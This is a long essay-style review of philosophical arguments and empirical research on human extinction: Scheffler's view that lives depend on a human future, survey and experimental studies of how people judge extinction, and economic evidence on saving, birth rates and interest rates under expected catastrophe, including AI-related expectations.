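Humanity will certainly end some day, which is a problem for the view that valuable lives need a human future. For a future to give people's lives value now, Johnston argues, it seems that some of the lives in it must be valuable too. It would hardly help to know that humans will survive as fodder for hungry aliens. But the last generation will have no successors, so on this view its members cannot have valuable lives. Then neither can the generation before them, and so on back to the present. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money and collapses when no new ones arrive.

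The philosopher Agnes Callard made the same argument in a column at the start of the coronavirus pandemic. She understands Scheffler's view from her own experience, and says that the thought of her sons' generation being the last fills her with "childlike panic". But since there will be a last generation, she concludes that Scheffler "had better be wrong". She thinks scientists and politicians should delay that generation's arrival as long as possible, while philosophers and other humanists work out what its members could still care about.

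Scheffler's best reply is that the regress works only if all value depends on the future, which he never claimed. Suppose that half of what makes life worthwhile is independent of the future, and the other half depends on how worthwhile the next generation's lives are. The last generation then has 50% of a fully worthwhile life. The generation before it has its own 50% plus half of 50%, or 75%, and the one before that has 87.5%. Ten generations before the end, the figure is above 99.9%. If all value depended on the next generation, every generation would have zero. The percentages are only illustrative, but the calculation shows that value can depend partly on the future without making all of history worthless.

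However, Scheffler sometimes makes a stronger claim than this reply allows. He writes that people need humanity to have a future "for the very idea that things matter" to keep a secure place in their thinking, which sounds like total dependence on that future. Johnston thinks ordinary joy refutes this, because people enjoy eating, conversation and music without waiting for later generations to confirm that the enjoyment was worth having. He also thinks that even in the last days people might feel thankful for all the good that human lives have contained.

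The argument also raises the question of why so few people despair now. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Audiences laugh, but on Scheffler's view Alvy would have a point if the end were coming soon after his own death. Scheffler accepts that the distant end of humanity bothers almost nobody. He isn't sure that people have a reason to react differently to a distant end than to a near one, and guesses that they don't know how to fit billions of years into their ideas about what matters, which would explain their calm but not justify it. If the dependence is only partial and fades over the generations, as in the calculation above, people have a good reason to be calm about a remote end and troubled by a near one.

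### Panic or sadness

Callard and the economist Robin Hanson disagree about what people would do in the infertility scenario. In "Future Generations", an episode of the podcast *Minds Almost Meeting*, Callard says that imagining herself in it fills her with panic and dread, more than imagining her own death or even the deaths of everyone she knows. She expects a society of people in that state to become less cooperative, much as James and Cuarón predicted.

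Hanson expects people to be sad but carry on. He says people in real disasters are usually more helpful than disaster films suggest. He compares infertility to living in a small colony on Mars and watching an asteroid destroy the earth, killing 99% of humanity. The colonists would grieve, but might be even more committed to the remaining 1%. He thinks a last generation would take life more seriously and try to end the human story well.

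Callard answers that floods and invading armies threaten people from outside and can bring them together, whereas infertility would hurt nobody directly and would be "just a piece of knowledge". She also rejects the comparison with Mars, because the colonists still have a future and an infertile humanity has only "the nothingness". These differences seem real, and they make evidence from earthquakes less relevant than Hanson suggests. But Callard is generalizing from the panic she feels when she pictures the scenario for a few minutes, and people living through it would have decades to adjust.

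Game theory offers some support for Callard. Two selfish players who know which round of a repeated game is the last have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Hanson points out that cooperation can survive if nobody knows which round is the last, and thinks that humanity is in this position. That may well be true today, but the point doesn't apply to the infertility scenario, where everyone knows which generation is the last. People there would still meet the same neighbours for the rest of their lives, however, and have ordinary reasons to treat them decently.

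Hanson also describes two civilizations with ten billion people each in total. One has a billion people in each of ten generations, and the other has a million in each of 10,000. He says people clearly prefer the long-lived one, which suggests that they value a connection across time. Callard suspects they prefer it because they picture themselves living far from the end, where they can avoid thinking about it. Hanson doesn't remember whether he ever surveyed people on the question, so the preference is uncertain.

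Their disagreement about behaviour matters less for Callard's larger worry, that humanity is a "pyramid scheme". Hanson compares this to a world in which everyone lives only to help others, so nobody receives the benefit. He says it might be enough if each person gave even a tenth of the weight to their own life. If people did despair as Callard predicts, he would conclude that they had hoped humanity would last a certain length of time and that it had fallen short. On that view, a long enough history could satisfy them, even though it would eventually end.

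### Reasons to care about future generations

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler asks what reasons people have to care whether humanity survives and flourishes. Moral philosophers often appeal to a duty of benevolence, which applies to people regardless of what they care about. Scheffler instead starts from people's existing attachments, and Altshuler describes four reasons that Scheffler draws from them.

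One reason to care about future generations is love of humanity. Scheffler thinks people show this love when they work so hard on things that later generations will use, and someone who loves humanity has a reason to want it to last. Another reason is that people value many particular things, such as languages, sciences and recipes, which only successors can preserve. A third is that people have an interest in their successors doing well, because the value of their own activities depends on it. The fourth is reciprocity. If future people help to make our lives worthwhile, we should do something for them in return.

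The reason from self-interest depends on the afterlife conjecture, and it may not extend beyond a few generations. Love of humanity and the wish to preserve things would still be reasons even if the conjecture were false. A botanist who would happily go on classifying mosses in an infertile world could still love humanity and want botany to continue. Reciprocity is the oddest of the four reasons because future people do not set out to help anyone alive today, but if Scheffler is right, they help just by coming into existence.

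People with a person-affecting view can accept all four reasons, but the reasons are weaker for people who lack the attachments involved. James's unconcerned fossil expert may not love humanity or care much who reads his papers. A utilitarian could still tell him that he has a duty to help humanity survive, while Scheffler would have to appeal to something the expert already values and would be sorry to see end.

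## How people behave when they expect the end

No generation has known that it was the last, so researchers cannot directly test Scheffler's prediction that its members would lose heart. They have instead studied how people behaved when they lived through smaller endings or expected larger ones.

### A game world about to be deleted

In the winter of 2011–12, the Korean company XLGames ran a private trial, or closed beta test, of ArcheAge, an unreleased online game in which players fight, trade, farm and build houses in a shared medieval world. At the end of the trial, the company would delete every character and all their possessions. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) analysed 275,274,108 records of what 81,174 players did during the eleven-week trial. The title contradicts a saying often attributed to Martin Luther, that he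 would plant his apple tree even if he knew the world would go to pieces tomorrow.

As a group, the players hardly changed. They were about as active at the end as before. The share of their wealth that they spent each week stayed steady or fell slightly, although Kang and colleagues had expected them to spend their game money while it could still buy something. Chat in the social channels did not get gloomier. Killing a character of one's own race, which the game treats as murder, became more common relative to permitted combat towards the end, but only 334 players, fewer than one in 200 of everyone who had taken part, did it in the last two weeks.

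Kang and colleagues found larger changes when they compared each player's last day with that player's usual days. On the last day, players did less to improve their characters, gaining fewer levels, changing their characters' abilities less and taking on fewer quests. They interacted more with one another, sending and receiving more mail, exchanging more items and forming more groups.

The players' own departure seems enough to explain the drop in levelling, whether or not the world was ending, so the drop is not clear evidence for Scheffler's view that long-term projects would suffer most. The analysis included 6,242 players who quit before the end, while the game world carried on, and the same activities fell most on their last days too. Someone who is about to leave for good has no use for another level.

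Players who quit early were more likely to kill other players and to delete their own characters on their last day. Those who stayed to the end were not especially prone to killing, so losing the game world together didn't seem to make them vicious. It may not have made them kinder either. People who quit a game early have often stopped caring about it and the people in it, which could explain the difference between the groups.

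A game is weak evidence about human extinction. Nobody died, and the players still had jobs and families when the server closed. ArcheAge was also coming back, with a fifth closed test and an open test before its launch, and some players may have played in the three earlier tests. Scheffler also names games as a possible exception to his prediction.

### Saving and the fear of nuclear war

People save so that they can spend later, so someone who doubts they will have a future has less reason to save. During the Cold War, the economist Joel Slemrod looked for this effect by comparing countries whose people differed in how likely they thought a world war was.

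Slemrod (1990), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared nineteen mostly rich OECD countries between 1981 and 1984. After he adjusted for other influences on saving, a 10 percent increase in the share of people who thought a world war likely went with a private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower. This is a large difference, equivalent to a saving rate of 7.9% instead of 12%. But with only nineteen data points, unrelated peculiarities of two or three countries could account for much of it.

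Later work on individuals found the same pattern. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50%, and by 1989 only 29% did. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990 and found that people who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and planned to save less, even after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. *Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings?* (Russett and colleagues, 1994) found that in much of the period from 1948 to 1993, Americans saved less when they thought war was more likely.

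These studies use three different kinds of data, so their agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. It is less clear what people feared. Many people who expected a nuclear war must have expected some survivors, but savings would be of little use even to survivors if the banks no longer existed.

In a 2011 field experiment, reported in *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) offered members of a religious group prizes payable before or after 21 May, the day the group believed the world would end. Changing the size of the prizes did not change the members' behaviour, which suggests that they sincerely believed the prophecy. But anyone who expects to be gone by 22 May will see no point in money that arrives on the 23rd, whether or not they think other people will still be here.

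### Why the end of humanity looks like one's own death

The same ambiguity runs through all the saving data, and a little algebra shows why. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, use *m* for the chance that a person dies in a given year and *M* for the chance that humanity goes extinct in it. Someone who cares only about their own spending will enjoy next year's money only if neither happens, so they multiply its value by

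(1 − *m*)(1 − *M*).

If a person's own risk of death and the risk of extinction are both 1%, the chance of surviving both is 0.9801. Doubling either risk lowers it to 0.9702. A selfish saver should therefore cut saving by the same amount after bad news from a doctor as after equally bad news about an asteroid.

People seem to save and invest less when they expect to die sooner. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reviews several examples. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Cold War surveys also found less saving among Americans who feared nuclear war (the review mistakenly reports more). But neither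 the Malawians nor the Huntington's carriers expected humanity to end, so the drop in saving under the threat of nuclear war could easily be the same reaction to a shorter life.

The equivalence does not hold for people who also care about their descendants. If births in a family exactly replace deaths, Growiec and Prettner's formula for the family line becomes 1 − *M*. It no longer includes the parent's own risk of death, because the children can spend what the parent saved, but it still includes the risk of extinction, which would kill the children too. Such a parent should react more strongly to news of an asteroid than to a diagnosis of a fatal illness, and researchers could in principle look for that difference.

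Even if people save less when they expect a catastrophe, that would not show that they care whether humanity continues. A father who stops paying into his daughter's university fund because he expects a nuclear war is thinking of her early death, and may have no view on whether humans should exist in the year 3000. Universal infertility would be a cleaner test because nobody would die early, but no country has ever experienced it. Selfish people would have no reason to save less, and might save more for an old age without young workers. Only people saving for descendants not yet born would have reason to stop.

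Growiec and Prettner conclude from their model that the more likely people think extinction is, the less they value the future and the less they will invest in anything long-term, including preventing extinction. They allow an exception for measures that people believe would lower the risk. This exception seems to cover nearly all the relevant cases, because hardly anyone supports a safety measure they expect to fail. Some survey evidence also goes against the idea that expecting the end makes people passive. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now* reports that people who thought the world would end soon were more willing to support extreme action against current threats.

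Even if the effect exists, it would be hard to see in ordinary behaviour. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average. An extinction risk of one in a thousand a year would add a tenth of a percentage point to that rate.

### Interest rates and people who expect AI catastrophe

Chow and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole economies. If many people expected AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich, they would save less now, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract money. In the simplest model, the interest rate after inflation is

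*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*,

where *ρ* is impatience, including the risk of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *σ* is how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%.

When Chow and colleagues first made this argument, in an online post, long-term real interest rates were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or investors were badly underestimating it. But even a high rate would not have shown that investors feared extinction. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) show that in a standard model "doom" (extinction) and "bliss" (limitless wealth) affect prices identically, because savings are useless after both. They also found that yields on US government bonds fell by more than 0.12 percentage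 points on average around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Their model implies that the releases led investors to expect slower growth, to think doom or bliss less likely, or both.

Whether interest rates would rise depends on the model, and the economist Caleb Maresca of New York University has published one in which they rise and one in which they fall. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households with more wealth when advanced AI arrives will control more of the AI labour, so households compete for wealth beforehand and push interest rates up. In his later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. If the later model is right, we can infer little from low rates about what investors expect from AI,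 and even less about how they feel about extinction.

A simpler problem with household surveys is that people have more immediate worries about AI than extinction. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations about Saving* (2026), a Boston Fed paper by Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, reports that workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their pay. These workers may be short of money, or expect to be, rather than expecting the end of humanity.

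A few people say they have stopped saving because they expect human extinction. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about AI, told the Atlantic's Matteo Wong that he puts nothing into his retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Wong (2025) reports in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gave a similar reason, though he also expected everything to be automated by the time he could draw a pension. Both men work full time on preventing an AI catastrophe, so not saving doesn't mean they are indifferent to what happens to humanity.

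The economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have often challenged people who predict AI doom to bet on it. *You can't really bet on doom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that someone who expects a gradual catastrophe could bet against AI companies. But nobody could collect winnings after a sudden extinction. Caplan got around this problem in 2017 by paying the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 up front, on condition that Yudkowsky pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. A bet like this can show that someone believes a prediction, but not whether they long for extinction or dread it.

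### Panic and cooperation in disasters

Callard expects people in an infertile world to turn on one another. Hanson expects them to pull together, partly because people behave better in disasters than films suggest. Most disaster researchers would agree with Hanson about disasters. From the 1950s onwards, the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli and his colleagues interviewed survivors of fires, floods and explosions, and found that blind panic was rare and that neighbours usually did much of the early rescue work. The psychologist John Drury and his colleagues found that survivors of the 2005 London bombings also remembered far more help than selfishness, although most had been among strangers and many had thought they might die.

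Evidence from shipwrecks is less reassuring. Frey, Savage and Torgler compared the Titanic, which took more than two and a half hours to sink, with the Lusitania, which sank in 18 minutes. Women and children had a better chance of surviving on the Titanic, while fit young adults had a better chance on the Lusitania. One explanation is that social norms need time to override fear, in which case people might behave well if humanity had decades left. But Elinder and Erixson examined eighteen shipwrecks and found that the Titanic was unusual, because women generally survived less often than men, and crew more often than passengers.

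Kang and colleagues describe an accidental plague in the online game World of Warcraft, when a programming error let a disease spread from one player's character to another. Some players deliberately used their pets to carry it into crowded areas, and some sold fake cures. Others healed the sick or went off to die alone so as not to infect anyone.

Life continued after all of these disasters. People who help dig out a neighbour can expect to live next door to her for years, and even a man giving up his seat in a lifeboat could suppose that somebody would tell his children. The research makes it hard to believe that bad news alone turns people into savages, but it provides little evidence about whether they would stay cooperative for fifty years with no generation to follow them.

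### Falling birth rates

Having children is the only way most people can contribute to humanity's survival, and they are having fewer. The United Nations estimated that women were having about 2.25 children each worldwide in 2024, just above the 2.1 or so that keeps a population steady. In South Korea the figure was 0.75. At that rate, 100 people have about 14 grandchildren. Spears and Geruso write in *After the Spike* (2025) that most people now live in countries with fewer than two children for every two adults. They expect the world's population to be falling by the 2080s. Births worldwide peaked at 146 million in 2012, according to *Think of the children* (Le Page, 2025), an article about the book.

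One argument treats small families as a revealed preference about human extinction. People tell pollsters that extinction would be bad, but many have only one child or none. By this reasoning, if they really minded whether humanity continued, they would have more children, or at least feel some guilt about not having them.

One couple's decision about having children has almost no effect on whether humanity continues. If every two adults had 1.5 children from now on, each generation would be three quarters the size of the one before, ignoring early deaths. Eight billion people would shrink to about 450 million in ten generations, and to one person in about eighty generations, or 2,400 years. A couple who have a third child for humanity's sake bear most of the burden of raising it themselves and hardly delay extinction. As with any other public good, people can want humanity to continue and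 still not contribute to it.

This reply seems decisive against the inference from small families to indifference, but it works equally well in the other direction.

Most couples who had seven children in 1900 lacked reliable contraception, and many needed help on the farm, so large families don't prove that parents were devoted to future generations.

Collective choices would be better evidence, because a government can shift the birth rate and one couple can't. South Korean governments have spent heavily on encouraging births for about twenty years, but voters who approve of the spending may be thinking of their pensions. Other people have small families because they believe a less crowded planet could support human life for longer. Spears and Geruso argue that depopulation would do more harm than good, but even if these parents are mistaken, they care about humanity's future.

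## Experiments on whether extinction is worse than near-extinction

Savings and birth rates depend on so many motives that they are weak evidence of whether people mind the end of humanity itself. Psychologists have asked people directly, using a comparison from a work of moral philosophy.

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is the best outcome and the death of everyone is the worst. Parfit thought most people would see a larger gap between peace and 99% dead than between 99% and 100% dead, but he believed the second gap was "very much greater". He wrote that the earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and that civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If civilization is 5,000 years old and lasts the full billion,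 and its whole history is scaled down to a single day, everything so far has taken less than half a second.

People with quite different values could agree with Parfit, including those who do not believe that more people are always better. A utilitarian would regret the loss of the happiness that future people would have had. Someone who cares little about total happiness might regret the loss of science, art and progress towards a just world, because the highest achievements would come in later centuries.

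In the version that psychologists later used, the smaller disaster kills 80% of people instead of 99%. Out of eight billion, that is 6.4 billion deaths, and extinction adds the remaining 1.6 billion. If only deaths count, going from no disaster to 80% dead is four times as bad as going from 80% to 100%. If future lives also count and the survivors would recover, the second step is worse as long as more than 4.8 billion people would have lived later, because those lives are lost in addition to the 1.6 billion deaths.

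On Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, a person could give each of them one two-millionth of the weight of a present life and still agree with Parfit. A slight discount on future lives is therefore unlikely to explain why people disagree with him. They may give those lives no weight, not think of them, or doubt that there would be many of them or that they would be good.

### Five versions of the question

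Schubert and colleagues were the first to test Parfit's prediction. In a preliminary study, most of the 183 American participants called extinction bad. On average, participants felt strongly about preventing it (6.0 on a seven-point scale) and rated funding work to reduce the risk as more important than funding areas such as education and health care (5.4). Indifference to extinction is therefore unlikely to explain how people answer Parfit's question.

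For the main experiments, Schubert and colleagues recruited 1,251 British adults through the paid-survey website Prolific, along with 855 Americans, and randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. The control version listed three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that "immediately kills 80% of the world's population", and one that kills 100%. They avoided the word "peace" because people have warm feelings about it, and lowered 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable. The lower figure also makes a simple count of deaths less lopsided, because a 99% catastrophe would kill 99 times as many people as the step from there to extinction, while an 80% catastrophe would kill four times as many.

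The other four versions each changed something:

- **Zebras:** the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras, whose loss would hardly affect people.
- **Sterilization:** nobody dies, but 80% or 100% of people immediately become unable to have children.
- **Reminder:** the deaths are the same as in the control version, but a paragraph asks participants to consider the long-term consequences. It points out that humanity could recover and have a long future if some people survive, and has no future if nobody does.
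- **Utopia:** unless everyone dies, humanity eventually lives for a very long time in a world "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. Extinction means the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture.

Participants first ranked their three outcomes. Only those who ranked the outcome with no catastrophe first and the 100% disaster last then judged which difference was greater "in terms of badness". Schubert and colleagues counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between 80% and 100%. The last two columns below show the people counted this way as a share of everyone who read that version, including those who did not get past the ranking.

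| Version | UK | US | UK, everyone | US, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) | 19% | 16% |
| Zebras | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) | 40% | 32% |
| Sterilization | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) | 38% | 26% |
| Reminder | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) | 39% | 33% |
| Utopia | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) | 67% | 60% |

Parfit predicted the control result correctly. About four in five people who answered the question thought the larger difference was between no catastrophe and 80% dead. Every change in wording moved people towards his own view, but only the utopia version produced a clear majority for it.

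The ranking step could have distorted these comparisons, because it removed between 8% and 22% of participants, depending on the version. Some of those removed were probably careless. Others may have thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to survive in a ruined world, in which case they did not find extinction uniquely bad. Including everyone lowers all the percentages but leaves the pattern much the same.

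A few of the published numbers are wrong. For the British sample, Schubert and colleagues report chi-square statistics, which measure how far the results depart from what would be expected if the wording made no difference. They give 8.82 for zebras against control and 30.30 for utopia against control, but their own counts imply about 20 and 119. The 8.82 is identical to the American figure, so it is probably a copying error. Their total of 2,507 participants is also slightly more than the 2,485 in the British, American and student samples they describe. None of this weakens the findings, since both corrected statistics are larger than the printed ones.

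### Students and people who work on extinction risk

Schubert and colleagues also gave the control and utopia versions to 196 Oxford students. Of those who ranked the outcomes as expected, 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the control version and 77% in the utopia version.

However, a third of the students in the control version ranked the outcomes in some other order. Discussing the British results in the talk *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, Schubert (2018) advised against reading much into unexpected rankings, because online surveys always produce some strange answers. That seems reasonable for a tenth of an online sample, but carelessness seems less likely to explain the answers of a third of the Oxford students. Of all the students who read the control version, 24% found extinction uniquely bad, not far above the British public's 19%.

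The answers were very different among 71 people who named reducing existential risk, mainly the risk of human extinction, as their most important cause. Schubert and colleagues recruited them through social media groups and the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Even in the control version, which didn't tell them the future would be wonderful, 24 of 28 people (86%) in this group found extinction uniquely bad. In the utopia version, 35 of 37 (95%) did.

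Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgment may be a key reason why people devote themselves to preventing extinction. People may also learn it after they join the effective altruism movement. Parfit's comparison is well known among effective altruists, and many of the 71 participants had probably already read it along with his answer.

### When nobody dies

The sterilization version is the closest of these experiments to *The Children of Men*. In each country, fewer than half of participants thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater loss.

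The sterilization version is also the only one whose effect is in doubt. In the American sample, its difference from the control version had a *P* value of 0.059. If sterilization made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. But Schubert and colleagues appear to have used a correction that makes the test more cautious, and without it the same counts give 0.043. With the two countries combined, the shares are 39% for sterilization and 22% for the control. Removing the deaths therefore probably makes extinction stand out more, though perhaps by less than the British figures suggest.

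This doesn't refute Scheffler, who expects people to find universal infertility catastrophic. A participant could think it the worst thing that could ever happen and still judge that 80% of people becoming sterile would account for most of its badness. The question also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Someone who finds the two differences almost equal gives the same answer as someone who finds one a hundred times greater than the other.

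Counting victims gives the same four-to-one ratio for sterilization as for deaths in the control version. The smaller disaster leaves 6.4 billion people unable to have children, and universal sterility adds only 1.6 billion. A participant who thinks about couples who want a baby therefore has as much reason to choose the first 80% as one who counts deaths, which would explain why so many people did not switch.

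Other features of the scenario could affect answers in the opposite direction. Only universal sterility leaves today's children to grow old with nobody younger to look after them, so participants could call extinction the greater loss out of sympathy for those children, even if they didn't care whether anyone is alive in a thousand years. Participants also had to work out for themselves that universal sterility would end humanity, and some may have assumed that doctors would find a cure.

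Parfit later described a simpler case, in which everyone chooses to live a long life and no future people exist. This is much like the voluntary childlessness that Torres discusses. If researchers put this case to the public, people could not be objecting to early deaths or to couples being denied children.

### Inattention or a different moral view

Schubert and colleagues attribute the control result mainly to people feeling for the victims, most of whom die in the smaller disaster too, and neglecting the centuries that would follow. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, similarly described the result as a gut feeling that people give up when they have to reflect.

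The reminder supports this explanation best, because it described the same deaths as the control version but at least doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues also found that people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, were more likely to agree with Parfit. But the relationship was weak among Americans, with an odds ratio of 1.2, and people who do well on such puzzles may differ from others in ways other than how carefully they think.

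Reminding participants in bold type to consider "the long-term consequences" directs their attention, but it also hints at what the researchers think is relevant and tells participants that humanity could recover, which some of them may have doubted. Someone who expects the survivors of an 80% disaster to die out within a few decades will see little difference between that disaster and extinction, and so could share all of Parfit's values and still give the opposite answer.

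Even after the reminder, half of the British participants and three fifths of the Americans gave more weight to the first 80%. They had just read about the future, so they probably hadn't overlooked it, but some may expect it to be bad. Schubert thinks pessimism may be one of the main reasons why people don't consider extinction so important, and mentions an early study in which participants expected the future to be slightly worse than the present. In the preliminary study that his team published, however, people expected it to be slightly better, averaging 4.5 on a scale where 4 meant about as good. Those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse (*r* = 0.51), so expectations seem to matter even if most people aren't pessimistic.

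The zebra result fits two explanations. Participants may have thought less about the suffering of individual zebras, as Schubert and colleagues suppose, or they may value zebras mainly as a species and people mainly as individuals. Conservationists who approve of culling deer but would never approve of culling people seem to hold a view like the second, and not because they overlook the suffering of individual deer. Sympathy for human victims can't be the whole explanation for giving more weight to the first 80% of deaths, since most participants did the same for zebras.

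The utopia version produced the largest effect, but it also changed the most things at once, promising that recovery was certain and that the future would be long and wonderful. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, compared it to "leading the witness" and thought participants might just be going along with the argument. Schubert called the wording "very strong" and said a milder description might persuade fewer people. The result shows that most people are willing to give a good enough future more weight than 6.4 billion deaths, but not how many would do so for the future they actually expect.

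The Unjournal reads the control answers as evidence that people's quick intuitions are not those of a total utilitarian, who thinks the best world is the one with the most happiness. Research on how people value populations partly supports this. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of one million people whose lives were neither good nor bad, and then to add one extremely happy person. Participants rated the change 5.1 on average, on a scale where 4 meant equally good and 7 meant much better. Most people therefore do not seem to share Narveson's view that creating a happy person is morally neutral, so a strict person-affecting view is unlikely to explain why four in five disagreed with Parfit.

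The same people may still not think that a larger population is always better. In another experiment, Caviola and colleagues described pairs of happy civilizations that would last for millions of years. Participants preferred 10,000 people at a time to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. Someone with this preference might be unmoved by an estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, but may still want a civilization of one billion to last a million years. These answers therefore cast more doubt on the utilitarian reason for agreeing with Parfit than on the reason based on art and science.

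It is also unclear how far such answers reflect people's values. *The long term future*, a survey of 403 college-educated Americans for a planned book on longtermism, included a similar choice between one billion and ten billion people per generation. The 74 respondents who strongly preferred the smaller civilization most often cited resources and crowding, although the question had ruled out both problems. But 125 respondents had no preference, and it is harder to attribute all their answers to a fear of crowding.

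People also seem to give suffering more weight than happiness. Caviola and colleagues found that, on average, participants thought about 62% of the people in a population had to be happy for the population to be good overall, even when told that the happy and unhappy people had equally intense experiences. Someone with this view has a reason to give more weight to a catastrophe's victims than to the happiness of people in the distant future, and might still hold the view after more thought.

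Reflection did make a modest difference in one of their later experiments. Participants compared 1,000 extremely happy people with the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 who were less happy. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant equally good and higher numbers favoured the larger group, those who had to rely on intuition averaged 3.3 and those who had to think carefully averaged 3.9. Careful thought made people less opposed to the larger group but did not make them prefer it. An evaluator quoted in The Unjournal's *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022* objects that these experiments assume an unrealistic "hedonic arithmetic", and that choices between populations may not reveal what people value.

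Both explanations are probably right about different people. In Britain, 23% found extinction uniquely bad without prompting, and another 23% did not find it uniquely bad even when it would prevent a utopia. That leaves about half whose answer seems to depend on the wording, and the American figures are similar. In a blog post about their results, Schubert and colleagues say that views on extinction may be "relatively unstable", partly because most people have not thought much about it. For this middle group, the control answers may reflect a first reaction to an unfamiliar question more than a moral view.

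### Later work

The American and Oxford experiments replicated the British findings, except for the doubtful sterilization result, but the same three psychologists ran all of them. No independent team appears to have published a direct replication since 2019.

The closest follow-up is by Coleman and colleagues, who include one of those psychologists, but they did not report repeating Parfit's comparison. They write that comparing extinction with other catastrophes would be valuable. They also acknowledge that they did not rigorously examine how much moral priority people give to those already alive, which one would need to know to choose between the two explanations.

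Existing samples are also narrow. Only 35% of the British participants were women, and The Unjournal doubts that people who take surveys on Prolific represent the general public. In May 2025, the Oregon Research Institute began a larger project, *The End of the World*, whose description calls the existing research "scanty". The researchers plan nationally representative surveys and experiments on how people think about human extinction and the disasters that might cause it.

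## How Americans and Chinese rate and rank extinction

Parfit's comparison can show which of two losses people find greater, but not what they would prioritize over preventing extinction. Coleman and colleagues examined these priorities in five studies with 2,147 participants. Three were surveys, and their main results are below. The other two were experiments on 1,568 Americans in early 2023.

| | US, July 2022 | China, February 2023 | US, March 2024 |
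|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 185 | 143 | 251 |
| Extinction within a century would be bad | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.1% |
| Neither good nor bad | 24.9% | 21.0% | 27.1% |
| Good | 6.5% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Median estimate of its likelihood | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Median likelihood at which it should be the top priority | 30% | 40% | – |

### Bad, good or neither

The shares who called extinction bad are lower than the 78% that Schubert and colleagues found when they offered no neutral answer, but attitudes probably changed very little between the surveys. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.6 in both, although the scales had slightly different labels.

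The wording also mattered within the 2024 survey. In one question, 66% said that extinction would be bad. The next question asked how bad it would be, from "not bad at all" to "extremely bad", and 74% answered above the middle of the scale. So at least 19 people must have called extinction good or neutral and then rated it fairly bad.

These results support the claim that hardly anyone wants humanity to end. "Bad" answers outnumbered "good" ones by about ten to one among Americans and nearly eight to one among the Chinese. The results don't support the stronger claim that nearly everyone wants humanity to continue, since about a third of participants did not call extinction within a century bad.

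The answer "neither good nor bad" is hard to interpret. Some people who chose it may not care whether humans go extinct. Others may have thought that extinction would be bad for people but equally good for animals. There was no "don't know" option, so people with no opinion probably chose the neutral answer too.

Even fewer people may think extinction would be good than the table suggests. The three "good" shares come from only 12, 13 and 17 people, and some people who take online surveys answer carelessly to collect the reward. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) surveyed 11,114 American adults for the Pew Research Center and found that 6% said they used a social network that Pew had made up, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station.

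Coleman and colleagues' American samples were probably cleaner than that, because they came from Prolific. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) found that people on Prolific were more likely to pass attention checks and follow instructions than people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. But a dozen careless people would be enough to produce the whole "good" share in the 2022 survey, though not the neutral share, which is about four times as large.

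### Progress, duty and pain

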